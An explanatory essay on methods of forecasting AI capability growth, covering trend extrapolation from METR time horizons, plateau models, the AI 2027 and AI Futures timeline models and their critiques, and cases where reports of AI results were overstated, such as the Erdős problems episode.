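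Each of these dates is defensible. Someone who thinks larger networks and more computing power have driven progress throughout will choose 2012 or 2019. But Alexander also states the rule more strictly, as the median time until a trend "changes shape", counted from the last change, and September 2024 fits that wording better. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures of ability and found that separate lines for reasoning models and other models best fit the ECI, the time horizon and a set of mathematics tests. If the arrival of reasoning models was a change of shape, the chance of another within two years is about 54%.

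Under the rule, a trend can also end by speeding up, as this one did in 2024, so the 54% figure is not the chance of stagnation.

The choice of start date also limits which growth rate a forecaster may use. The doubling time since 2019 is seven months, which implies a one-month horizon 27 months after Claude Opus 4.6, and a seven-year-old trend has a 76% chance of lasting that long. For models since 2024, the doubling time is 89 days, which shortens the wait to 11 months, but a trend about two years old has only a 69% chance of lasting that long. Combining the recent rate with the seven-year history gives 88%, but this counts the steadiness of the old trend as support for the new one.

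The rule also assumes that we observe a trend at a random moment, which is doubtful. People tend to notice a trend once it has become dramatic, which may be late in its life. The rule also fails where a limit is known. For example, a woman of 100 will not live to 200. Alexander intends the rule only for "conditions of true ignorance", and admits that he does not know what its underlying probability distribution would mean for AI. It works as a very wide prior that a little real knowledge should override.

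### A forecast of a plateau

Alexander gives first place in his hall of fame to *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026). In February 2026, the three University of Pennsylvania researchers argued that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They used the time horizons of 15 models, each among the best of its day, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025.

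Ge and colleagues first fitted a single sigmoid to the 15 horizons. A sigmoid has an inflection point, where growth begins to slow. Their fit put it on 6 June 2025, already eight months in the past, whereas Kwa and colleagues had tried the same kind of curve and found an inflection point far in the future.

Much of the difference comes from how the two groups measured error. Kwa and colleagues fitted their trend to the logarithms of the time horizons, so a doubling counts equally at any length. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes. By that measure, a 10% miss on a model with a 100-minute horizon adds 100 to the total error, while putting GPT-2's two-second horizon 100 times too high adds only about 11. The last few models therefore determine almost the whole curve, and the fit provides little evidence about whether growth since 2019 has been exponential.

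Their second model separates two sources of ability:

horizon = *γ*₁ × base × (1 + *γ*₂ × reasoning)

Here "base" stands for what a model can do without step-by-step reasoning, "reasoning" is zero for models that lack it, and *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ are constants that the researchers estimate. Each ability depends on the model's release date through a link function, which sets the shape of its growth. Ge and colleagues tried a sigmoid, an exponential and a spline (a flexible curve made of joined polynomial pieces). The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 204, compared with 512 for the spline and 2,875 for the exponential.

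These scores are weaker evidence than they look. When *γ*₂ is close to zero, the exponential version turns into METR's simple exponential, which scored 340 on the same test. The more flexible version should be able to match that score, so its result, eight times worse, is probably due to the fitting procedure, which did not aim to minimise this error. Ge and colleagues say that the comparison is unfair and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it. Their two-part curve also has six adjustable constants for 15 models, while METR's has two.

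In the sigmoid version, base ability reached its inflection point on 21 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and reasoning ability was projected to reach its inflection point on 6 June 2026. On this account, base models were already levelling off, the arrival of reasoning hid the slowdown, and reasoning would soon level off too.

Ge and colleagues support this with a proof about the product of several sigmoids whose inflection points are spread out in time. The product grows exponentially at first, then at a falling percentage rate as the components level off one after another, and it is nearly flat after the last inflection point. A series of technologies can thus produce nearly exponential growth for as long as new ones keep arriving, much as successive engines raised the airspeed record.

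But the plateau comes from the number of components in the formula. With two components, growth has to stop after the second, because the formula has no term for future inventions. Ge and colleagues say this is "baked into" their model, and leave it to others to judge whether a breakthrough as large as reasoning is likely. Their best point, which doesn't depend on any of the fits, is that METR's exponential contains the opposite assumption, that breakthroughs will keep coming at the old pace.

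They presented the plateau as a plausible alternative and said they did not aim at a rigorous forecast. The version at the International Conference on Machine Learning has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, though its abstract repeats the modest aim. The earlier title was a question, which fits the analysis better.

Claude Opus 4.6 appeared in the same month as the preprint, with a horizon of about 12 hours. Alexander reproduces a chart on which the next model after the analysis is far above the predicted curve. A rough calculation also counts against the single sigmoid. A sigmoid is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, and OpenAI's o3, released seven weeks before the inflection date, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The ceiling would therefore be roughly four hours, and even half of the estimate for Opus 4.6 is well above that.

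The two-part model is harder to judge because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so a result from February could not favour one over the other. The February result counted against both. Extending METR's original trend from o3's 110 minutes, with a doubling every seven months, gives just under five hours by February 2026. This is less than half of what METR measured, although Alexander treats the episode as a victory for extending the trend. A METR researcher who had published forecasts on 14 January wrote the next month, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, that those for software engineering already looked much too conservative.

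Some of the jump may be noise. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* (2026), a LessWrong post, pointed out that Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was close to a straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2, and that some METR staff suspected the estimate of its 50% horizon was too high. METR's January revision explains little of the jump, since it raised Claude Opus 4.5's horizon only from the 289 minutes given in *How to game the METR plot* (2025) to 320 minutes.

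Later results do not show a plateau either. The best ECI score at Epoch AI rose from 153 in November 2025 to 162 in June 2026, and METR reported in its November 2026 update that capabilities were still improving rapidly. A curve that passes its inflection point in June flattens gradually, so the first months after that point are a weak test. Still, the two forecasts have been diverging for five months, and the evidence so far favours continued growth.

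### Why early data fit both curves

Ge and colleagues could propose a plateau, and METR an exponential, from nearly the same data because the two curves are almost identical at first. Let *K* be the ceiling. An exponential can be written as *K*eˣ, where *x* increases steadily with time, and the sigmoid that matches it early on is *K*eˣ ÷ (1 + eˣ). When the exponential has reached a share *p* of the ceiling, the sigmoid lies below it by

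shortfall = *p* ÷ (1 + *p*)

The table applies this to a quantity that doubles every seven months.

| Exponential, as a share of the ceiling | Sigmoid lies below it by | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 23 months before the exponential reaches the ceiling |
| 50% | 33% | 7 months before |
| 100% | 50% | when it reaches the ceiling |
| 800% | 89% | 21 months after |

A single time-horizon estimate is uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction, and Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), says that many people overstate its precision. One new model cannot reveal the slowdown until the true time horizon is about half of what the exponential predicts, which happens around the time the exponential would have reached the ceiling. Less than two years later, the exponential forecast is nine times the forecast with a ceiling.

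Averaging estimates from many models gives a more precise result than using one. If the errors in 16 estimates were independent, their average would be uncertain by a factor of only about 1.2, which is precise enough to detect a shortfall of 33%. In practice the gain is smaller, because only the newest models would show a shortfall and their errors are partly shared. Every model attempts the same tasks, and METR compares them all with the same human times.

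As METR has noted, the data also don't show how high the ceiling is. A new record can rule out a low ceiling, as Opus 4.6 ruled out one near four hours, but there could always still be one a few doublings above the latest model.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) tested this on METR's results from individual tasks. Jonas Moss used item response theory, the method behind many school tests, which estimates ability and difficulty together, as the ECI does. He let a task's difficulty vary around the level expected from the time it takes humans. He then tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. One is a straight line, which corresponds to an exponential in the time horizon. Two others can accelerate, and the fourth levels off.

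All four fitted about equally well, but they led to very different forecasts.

| Growth of ability | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

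A forecaster who reports only the first row gives a 14-month interval and leaves out the much larger uncertainty about which row is right. Moss adds that even these intervals are too narrow, because he treated METR's human times as exact. He concludes that forecasters have to rely on their priors to choose between the shapes.

His results do not suggest a slowdown has begun. The power law could have shown growth either faster or slower than exponential, and the data did not support slower growth. The saturating curve fits because it can level off after the period the data cover.

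Kwa replied that Moss had left out the models from before 2024, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would best fit the whole period since 2019. Moss added the older models and again found little difference between the four shapes, although none of the smooth curves followed a visible kink in the data. In a follow-up, Korenblit fitted two straight lines with a break in early 2024. They fit slightly better than a single line, a result Korenblit calls "a lean, not a clear win".

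A stricter test is to hide the later data. Epoch AI fitted each of its eight curves to the results up to a certain date, scored its predictions for the next six months, and then moved the date forward. This avoids the main weakness of the comparison by Ge and colleagues, because a curve with many constants can't score well just by closely matching the data it was fitted to. But none of the eight curves levels off, so while Epoch AI's results are good evidence that progress sped up after 2024, they provide no evidence about whether a plateau is coming.

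The word "steady" is also ambiguous, because the time horizon has grown exponentially while the ECI has risen in straight lines, though both describe many of the same models. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the shape of progress depends on the scale, and compares the problem to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same gain in intelligence as going from 85 to 100.

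Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the tasks on METR's scale that take people between two and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The two statisticians do not dispute the exponential growth in the horizons, but they see no reason why the relation between human time and difficulty should stay the same for tasks longer than today's. The curve could therefore flatten or steepen at longer horizons even if the models kept improving as before.

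### Who owes a model

Critics of extrapolation object that we can't tell from a chart whether a trend will continue unless we know what causes it. The physicist David Deutsch argues that, in science generally, someone who predicts that a statistical trend will continue without giving a specific account of its cause has explained nothing. Company revenues show how badly such predictions can go wrong. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about 300-fold in the three years to spring 2026. Six more years at that rate would take it to $2.7 quadrillion, about 24 times the present output of the world economy. People reject that forecast because of what they know about economies, since nothing in the revenue chart itself points to a limit.

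Alexander agrees that a causal model is better than a bare trend, but he argues that anyone who claims AI will never reach some frightening level must either be modelling the causes of progress or treating AI as a black box. In the first case, they should show that they have estimated the growth of data centres and the speed of algorithmic improvement, and explain where earlier models went wrong. In the second, he asks why Lindy's law is not their default. The slogan about sigmoids does neither, because it gives no date or height for the ceiling.

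This is a good answer to people who are confident that progress is about to stop, but it gives much less support to confidence that progress will continue. Alexander's formula and start date give the trend a 7 ÷ 17, or 41%, chance of lasting another ten years. A forecast that needs those ten years is therefore more likely to fail than succeed, unless its author adds an argument about causes. Over a year or two, it is mainly the person predicting a stop who needs to produce a model, but both sides need one when they look far enough ahead.

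Some forecasts of a slowdown do meet Alexander's demand. *METR Time Horizons* accepts that horizons had recently doubled about every 3.5 months, and attributes the speed to a rapid increase in spending on reinforcement learning. Companies could multiply that spending quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets. Once it becomes a large part, it can grow only as fast as the budgets, so the post predicts a return to doublings every seven months by the end of 2026 or during 2027. If this is right, two years at the faster pace would still have left horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would have made them. Anyone with the spending figures and a few more models can check the forecast's cause, rate and date.

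## The case for modelling the causes of progress

Forecasters who model causes estimate each driver of progress, such as growth in computing power, the number of researchers and the yearly improvement in algorithms. They then calculate a date from those estimates instead of extending a past trend.

The best-known models of this kind come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In *Beyond The Last Horizon*, the group calls a straight line "a great place for a forecast to start". Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives reasons for going beyond the trend. METR's line could bend downwards if computing power, staff or data grow more slowly than before, or upwards if AI speeds up AI research or if very long tasks require few skills that shorter ones do not.

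A causal model is also easier to correct. The researcher Tom Davidson built one that predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he expected, and with updated figures the same model predicts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Someone who had only extrapolated a trend could see that the forecast was wrong, but not which input had caused the error.

### How AI 2027 got from time horizons to a date

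*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a leading company will first have a "superhuman coder", defined as an AI that can do all the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it for each of its human research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget.

The simpler of their two models extends METR's 80% time horizon. The table gives their central estimates from April 2025, with a work-year counted as 2,000 hours.

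| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | METR's measurement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 work-years | 1.5 work-months | Judgement |
| Current doubling time | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | Judgement, from measured trends of 7, 3.5 and 2.5 months |
| Chance that doublings get shorter, stay the same or get longer | 45%, 45%, 10% | 40%, 50%, 10% | Judgement |
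| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 4 months | Judgement, from past falls in price |
| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 1.2 months | 1.2 months | Judgement |
| Speed-up of algorithmic progress from a superhuman coder | 8.5 times | 5.5 times | Judgement |

With Lifland's central values, going from 15 minutes to 10 work-years takes 16.3 doublings. That takes 73 months if every doubling takes 4.5 months, or 37 months if the first takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Adding four months for speed and cost and subtracting the companies' lead brings the totals to about 76 and 40 months.

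Those are months of progress at the 2024 pace, which the model then speeds up. In the model, half of AI progress comes from algorithms and half from computing power. AI's help multiplies the pace of the algorithmic half by 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. This roughly halves the wait, to 40 months with constant doublings and 21 months with shrinking ones. Counting from March 2025, the superhuman coder arrives in July 2028 in the first case and December 2026 in the second.

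Lifland and Jurkovic ran thousands of such calculations, drawing most inputs at random from wide ranges. Lifland's median was August 2027, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039.

They put more effort into the second model, which Lifland trusted more. It starts with the date when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR, then adds time for each way in which real work is harder. Lifland added 18 months for longer tasks, 3 for large codebases, 6 for working without automatic feedback, 10 for interacting projects, specialised skills, speed and cost together, and 5.5 for anything he had overlooked. His median was December 2028. Forecasters at FutureSearch used the same structure but added 18 months for the missing feedback and almost 15 for anything overlooked. Their median was 2032.

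After considering factors outside the models, Lifland gave a median of 2030, Jurkovic 2028 and FutureSearch 2033. The scenario's date was earlier than all three medians, although 2027 was among the most likely years in every model.

### When doublings get shorter

Growth is superexponential if it is faster than exponential, so that the doubling time itself shrinks. Let the first doubling take *T* months and each later one take a fraction *a* less time than the one before. Then

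time for *n* doublings = *T* × (1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ) ÷ *a*

As *n* grows, (1 − *a*)ⁿ approaches zero and the total approaches *T* ÷ *a*. If the first doubling takes 5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, the doublings take 5, 4.5, 4.05 months and so on. Infinitely many of them fit into 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 months, at which point the horizon is infinite. The starting value does not appear in the formula for the limit, as the table shows for a target of 10 work-years.

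| Starting horizon | Months if every doubling takes 5 months | Months if each takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 81 | 41 |
| 1 minute | 101 | 44 |
| 1 second | 130 | 47 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 260 | 49.8 |

If each doubling in the length of tasks an AI can manage takes the same time, starting from a worse AI greatly delays the forecast arrival date. If each doubling takes less time than the last, starting at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes delays it by less than nine months. The physicist who blogs as titotal pointed this out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), prompted by a Reddit user who had tried a 15-nanosecond start in the published code. In that test, the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, but the median moved to 2035 because only some of the simulations used doubling times that shrink.

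Lifland argues in the model's write-up that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lower the chance that doubling times are already shrinking, because the argument for shrinkage is stronger at long horizons. This is a fair defence of the model as he used it, but it means that the shape of the trend must come from an argument about long tasks and not from the measured starting point.

The first doubling time comes from the data, and a longer one would delay the limit in proportion. But Lifland and Jurkovic chose the 10%, and in the original model they gave it no range. The next table changes only the 10% and keeps the 15-minute start, the 5-month first doubling and the target of 10 work-years.

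| Each later doubling takes | Months to 10 work-years | Months until the horizon is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 20% less time | 24 | 25 |
| 10% less time | 41 | 50 |
| 5% less time | 57 | 100 |
| The same time | 81 | Never |
| 10% more time | 186 | Never |

All five rows match for the present, but their dates for the same milestone range from two years to more than fifteen years away, mostly because the assumed shape of the trend differs.

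Lifland and Jurkovic had two main arguments that doubling times would shrink. First, METR's time horizons had doubled every 3.5 months since 2024, compared with every seven months since 2019. Second, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step for humans than going from one-day to two-day tasks. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, AI would go from one-month to two-month tasks in roughly 40% less time than it took to go from one-day to two-day tasks.

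titotal found neither convincing. The recent data would look the same if progress had moved once to a faster but constant rate. As for long tasks, AI models learn from examples, and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of week-long ones. Lifland replied that going from 100 to 1,000 years probably is much easier than going from one day to ten. In a follow-up comment, titotal calculated that under the model's median values the horizon would go from 1,000 to 10,000 work-years in about five weeks, too short a time for new data, chips or staff to make a difference. No task on METR's scale is long enough to settle the question.

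titotal also fitted two superexponential curves to METR's 11 data points. One was the model's own formula, with its constants adjusted to the data, and the other was a formula titotal made up. The difference in fit was negligible. By 2030 the model's formula gives an infinite horizon, and the invented one gives a horizon of a few months.

### Errors the critique found

titotal's complaint about the fit to past data went further. With the median inputs and the speed-up from AI research included, the superexponential curve did not match METR's earlier results at all. Even the curve that Lifland and Jurkovic labelled "exponential" was superexponential, because they applied the speed-up to every case. A graph that the *AI 2027* authors had shared widely did match the data fairly well, but it came from neither model. Its caption had doublings getting 15% easier instead of 10%, and it left out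 GPT-2 and GPT-3, which would have made the match worse.

Another problem was that Lifland and Jurkovic's simulation used their own estimates of when AI would saturate RE-Bench, instead of the 2026 date given by the S-shaped curve they had fitted to past scores. The curve itself depended on a guess that scores would level off at about 2.0, well above the 1.5 they counted as saturation. If they had guessed 1.4, the curve would never have reached saturation.

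In April, *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* stated that changing the ceiling made little difference, but it had tested only ceilings near 2.0. A later revision added the words "within this range".

Lifland replied for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, his co-author on *AI 2027*. He defended guessing the ceiling because a freely fitted curve would have levelled off near 0.5, when reference solutions already scored 1.0. He also defended adjusting a fitted date by judgement. But he agreed that the shared graph did not represent the model, withdrew an argument for superexponential growth that titotal had shown to count against it, and accepted that the RE-Bench step might be unnecessary. The group paid titotal $500. titotal had also been wrong to say that the write-up omitted the saturation dates, which were in a table.

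The most instructive exchange was about how much AI speeds up research. titotal ran the model's formula backwards in time and found it implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. A reader objected that the test was unfair, because researchers in 2022 would not have used tools that slowed them down.

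In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a bug in this part of the code. They had meant to apply exponential growth only to the extra speed (the amount by which the multiplier exceeds 1), but the code applied it to the whole multiplier. The bug produced a multiplier of 3.06 instead of 1.87 halfway to the superhuman coder, and shifted the model's median by about nine months.

titotal's anomaly has the same cause. Under the intended formula the multiplier can never fall below 1, however far back one runs it, while under the faulty one it falls towards zero. The reader was right that nobody needs the formula for 2022, but the strange result for the past was a symptom of an error that also affected the future.

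Not everyone thinks a forecast has to pass such tests. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces many of the disagreements to how closely a model must match past data, and judges titotal too strict in several places. A forecaster who expects a new mechanism to take over does not need a curve that fits every old result. But the forecast then depends on the argument for that mechanism, and the forecaster cannot also cite the old results as support for the date.

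### The AI Futures Model

Lifland had already revised both models in May 2025. The median date for the arrival of a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in the simpler model, and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the second. The largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns, meaning that each further improvement in software takes more research than the last. It added 13 months to the simpler model's median and 8 months to the second's. The updated models still put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 at roughly 25% to 40%.

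The AI Futures Project replaced both models in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which relates the time horizon to effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms). If investment or hiring slows, effective compute grows more slowly, and so does the time horizon.

The calculation first estimates when an "automated coder" could replace a company's entire coding staff. It then estimates how long AI will take to match the best human researchers in "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Finally, it models what happens once AI does all the research. Progress accelerates only if AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. In some simulations AI far surpasses humans within months, and in others the acceleration fades until computing power grows.

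The earlier model had put the superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028, and the new one put it in 2032. The AI Futures Project attributes most of the shift to better modelling of how AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated, and says the modelling changes altered its views more than eight months of new evidence did. A change in how one mechanism is modelled can therefore move the forecast by years, which is a good reason both to revise a model and to avoid treating its median as a measurement.

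Lifland also adjusted the new date. With his inputs, the model gave late 2030 for the automated coder, but he moved this to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors and a possible shortage of training data. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to 2085.

The new model still has a parameter for how the difficulty of successive doublings changes. Thomas Kwa of METR observed in early 2026 that this parameter alone can move the predicted arrival of the first automated coder between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data on its value. One of the model's builders replied that purely exponential growth gives 2035 under their own settings, but advised against putting much weight on that date because it depends on other subjective inputs, such as the time horizon an automated coder needs.

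In January 2026, the group added a clarification of how its forecasts had changed since *AI 2027*. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a METR researcher published a simplified version of the model the following month. Simplifying the model does not supply the missing data, but it makes guesses easier to notice.

### A model with ranges for its inputs

Tadepalli's paper on the intelligence explosion shows another way to handle uncertain inputs. Tadepalli does not predict a date. In the paper's model, a self-sustaining acceleration requires two ratios to exceed 1. The first is

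efficiency returns = growth in efficiency ÷ growth in research input

where efficiency is the research output AI gets from a unit of computing power on tasks it can already do. If the ratio is above 1, each doubling of research input more than doubles the output of automated researchers. The other ratio, capability returns, compares research input with how fast AI takes over tasks that only humans could do. If AI takes them over too slowly, the remaining human tasks hold everything else back.

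| Input | Central value and range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency | 1.3 doublings a year (0.6 to 2.9) | Measured, but the four estimates disagree and Tadepalli chose their weights |
| Growth in research input | 1.2 doublings a year (0.9 to 1.7) | Staff counts, with a partly assumed range |
| Growth in the time horizon | 2.8 doublings a year (2.3 to 3.4) | Measured by METR |
| Share of horizon growth due to software | 46% (31% to 71%) | Estimated from growth in algorithms and computing power |
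| How quickly work thins out at longer task lengths | 1.31 (0.52 to 1.87) | Fitted to 15 METR tasks of over four hours |
| How well progress on one research task can replace progress on another | 0.61 (0 to 0.83) | Assumed, with a value from another model |

Tadepalli writes that no estimate of the last input exists, but learning its true value would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Poor measurement matters more in the AI Futures Model, where one of the least measured inputs can move the result by 22 years.

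The central value is 1.07 for efficiency returns (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability returns (0.60 to 8.22). Efficiency is therefore the more likely obstacle, and its central value is so close that a small choice can determine whether it is above or below 1. Tadepalli gave half the weight to an estimate based on the falling price of running AI models, because it comes closest to what the theory requires, and split the rest among three estimates about training models. The four estimates range from 0.13 to 1.7 doublings a year. With equal weights, efficiency returns would be 0.92 and the central case would no longer produce an explosion.

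Tadepalli's simulations hold some premises fixed. They assume that the same mathematical curve describes how common tasks are at every length above four hours, although the longest task in the sample with a measured human time took 18.5 hours. The model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which could be a major bottleneck. These choices affect every simulation equally, so the spread of results does not reflect uncertainty about them. Tadepalli therefore warns that the share of simulations with an explosion, 49%, should not be read as the probability of one.

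### What explicit guesses add

Forecasters who publish a model argue that everybody has to guess and that it is better to guess openly. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its inputs have empirical support and that the rest are intuitive guesses, and its website lets readers change the inputs. *The practical value of flawed models* describes one reader who distrusted the superexponential curve in the *AI 2027* code and set its probability to about zero. Lifland called the *AI 2027* model the "least bad" one available and invited others to build a better one.

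Later events support this defence. Because the models were explicit, titotal could find an unused curve and a nine-month bug could be corrected, neither of which would have been possible with intuition alone. The models also changed their builders' minds. Kokotajlo moved his forecast later, to 2028, largely because of the first model.

Openness does not remove the earlier objection that guesses put into a formula are still guesses. titotal drew six curves that arguably fit METR's data, given a plausible story for each, with arrival dates for superhuman coders ranging from less than a year away to never. A commenter on LessWrong argued that if a result is very sensitive to inputs chosen by intuition, the forecaster "might as well draw the graph by hand". The commenter still gave the forecasters' intuitions some weight because of their record, but regarded them as a different kind of evidence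 from a measured trend. Lifland largely agreed, and accepted that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast.

Both sides are right about different uses of a model. Writing down the guesses lets people find contradictions, catch errors and see which guess matters most, but the resulting date is still no more reliable than the weakest guess it depends on. A forecast can mislead readers who see the date and the graphs but not the guesses. titotal objected most to this, because people were basing life decisions on the forecast, and recommended plans that would work under very different futures.

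Lifland had hesitated to add a prominent warning because he feared that some readers would dismiss the forecast altogether. In December 2025 he and Jurkovic added a warning that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". A range of dates for each disputed input would have been more informative, because it would have shown that the shape of the curve affected the forecast far more than the starting horizon did.

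Such a range also shows what to measure next. For Tadepalli it is the growth of efficiency, and for the AI Futures Model it is whether doublings get easier at long horizons. To test the latter, METR would need many tasks that take people weeks or months, but in early 2026 it reported that even its enlarged set, mostly much shorter tasks, was nearly saturated.

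## Whether the source supports the claim

Trend lines and causal models both start from results that somebody else reported, and neither method can correct a result that the forecaster has misread. Checking a claim against its source is mostly clerical work. The forecaster first finds the earliest report, because later writers often copy one another, and compares it with the claim on the details that usually change in retelling: the tasks, the models, the date and what counted as success. The forecaster also checks who did the measuring, who paid for it and what they held back, then looks for someone else who has repeated the work.

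In November 2026, METR suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Newsroom America describes the study as heavily redacted, so outsiders can judge only part of its reasoning.

### How METR's chart lost its conditions

Far more people have seen METR's chart of time horizons than have read the paper behind it. In the paper's main forecast, Kwa and colleagues write that if their results carry over to real software work, the trend predicts that AI will be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years. The announcement, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), ends with a broader forecast that omits both this condition and the word "software".

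Social media users made broader claims. *The latest AI scaling graph*, a post by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, quotes a prediction about cognitive tasks in general. The table compares the three versions.

| | Paper | End of the announcement | Social media post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Many software tasks that take people a month | Projects that take people a month | Most of the messiest cognitive tasks of over an hour |
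| Success | Half of attempts | Not stated | "A reasonable job" |
| Date | Within five years | By the end of the decade | Within 12 months |
| Conditions | The trend continues and the results carry over to real software work | The trend continues | None given |

The last column also conflicts with Kwa and colleagues' finding that models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length. A horizon measured on their whole set of tasks is therefore too long for the messiest ones.

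Marcus and Davis praise the paper for describing its own limits, but accuse METR of making claims in its blog and social media posts that go far beyond anything the study supports. This criticism of the announcement is partly fair. METR does write "software tasks" in the summary, warns of "substantial model error" and admits that the best agents could not yet carry out substantive projects alone. But although the paper has a section on whether the tasks resemble real work, METR mentions in the announcement only that the paper discusses limitations.

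Marcus and Davis made slips too. They give the number of tasks as 107, but the paper has 170. They also suggest, without offering evidence, that publicists or generative AI may have written METR's posts. Ben West, one of the paper's two lead authors, posted the summary on a forum himself.

According to METR's newsletter, the trend predicts that AI agents will handle a large fraction of days-long or weeks-long software tasks "in under five years". West (2025), in *METR*, a forum post of the same date, gives the same sentence but with "in under a decade". The longer period matches the paper's own forecast, which allows for a tenfold error in measurement. A writer who quotes the newsletter therefore quotes METR accurately but omits that margin for error.

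The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes optimists who took the chart as proof that AGI was close, people worried about safety who took it as a sign of catastrophe, and chief executives who changed strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments. The article adds that MIT Technology Review called the chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI". The chart does not measure job losses or the chance of an AI takeover.

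The success threshold is the easiest qualification to leave out. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR in January 2026, warned that a 50% horizon does not mean people can hand over all shorter tasks to the AI. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. In the original paper, horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than those at 50%. OpenAI's o3, which had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes, would therefore have had an 80% horizon of roughly 18 to 28 minutes.

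Kwa still stands by the paper's long-run growth rate and by its extrapolation to a one-month horizon around 2030.

### Problems that somebody had already solved

Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a public list of many of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and marks each one as open or solved. In October 2025 Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, wrote about ten problems "listed as open" for which GPT-5 had turned up answers. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems, all of them open for decades. His post has since disappeared.

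On Bloom's list, "open" means only that Bloom does not know of a published solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found published solutions. Sellke's wording was accurate but Weil's was not, and anyone who had looked up Bloom's definition could have noticed the difference.

The corrections also contained errors. Bloom called Weil's claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", but The Decoder quoted him as saying "a dramatic misinterpretation", a milder charge. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had taken answers from the internet and passed them off as its own, and treated the episode as a sign that the path to superintelligence was becoming less clear. But Weil made the claim of originality, not the model. GPT-5 had found papers that the list's curator had missed, and Bloom said it was very useful for such searches. Finding papers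 is a real ability, although a different one from solving open problems.

Other people soon made Weil's mistake in good faith. On Christmas Day 2025 Kevin Barreto, now an undergraduate at Cambridge, announced that he and a friend had used GPT-5.2 to solve Erdős Problem 333. He believed it was the first that a language model had resolved on its own. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) quotes Barreto admitting that he had now "fallen for this twice".

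A team led by Google DeepMind found that such rediscoveries were common. In January 2026 it reported using the company's Gemini model to evaluate 700 conjectures from Bloom's list. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more, so more than two-thirds of the answers were already in the literature. Claims about human progress on the list need the same care. Bloom changed 111 problems from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but some of those changes only recorded that somebody had found or verified an old proof.

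Original solutions came soon afterwards. On 4 January 2026 Barreto and his friend Liam Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. In May OpenAI announced a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture and published comments from nine leading mathematicians alongside the proof. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a top mathematics journal without hesitation.

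Weil's blunder showed that one claim lacked support, but it was not evidence about what the next model could do. Anyone who had concluded from it that language models could not do original mathematics would have been wrong within three months.

### A proof that anyone can check

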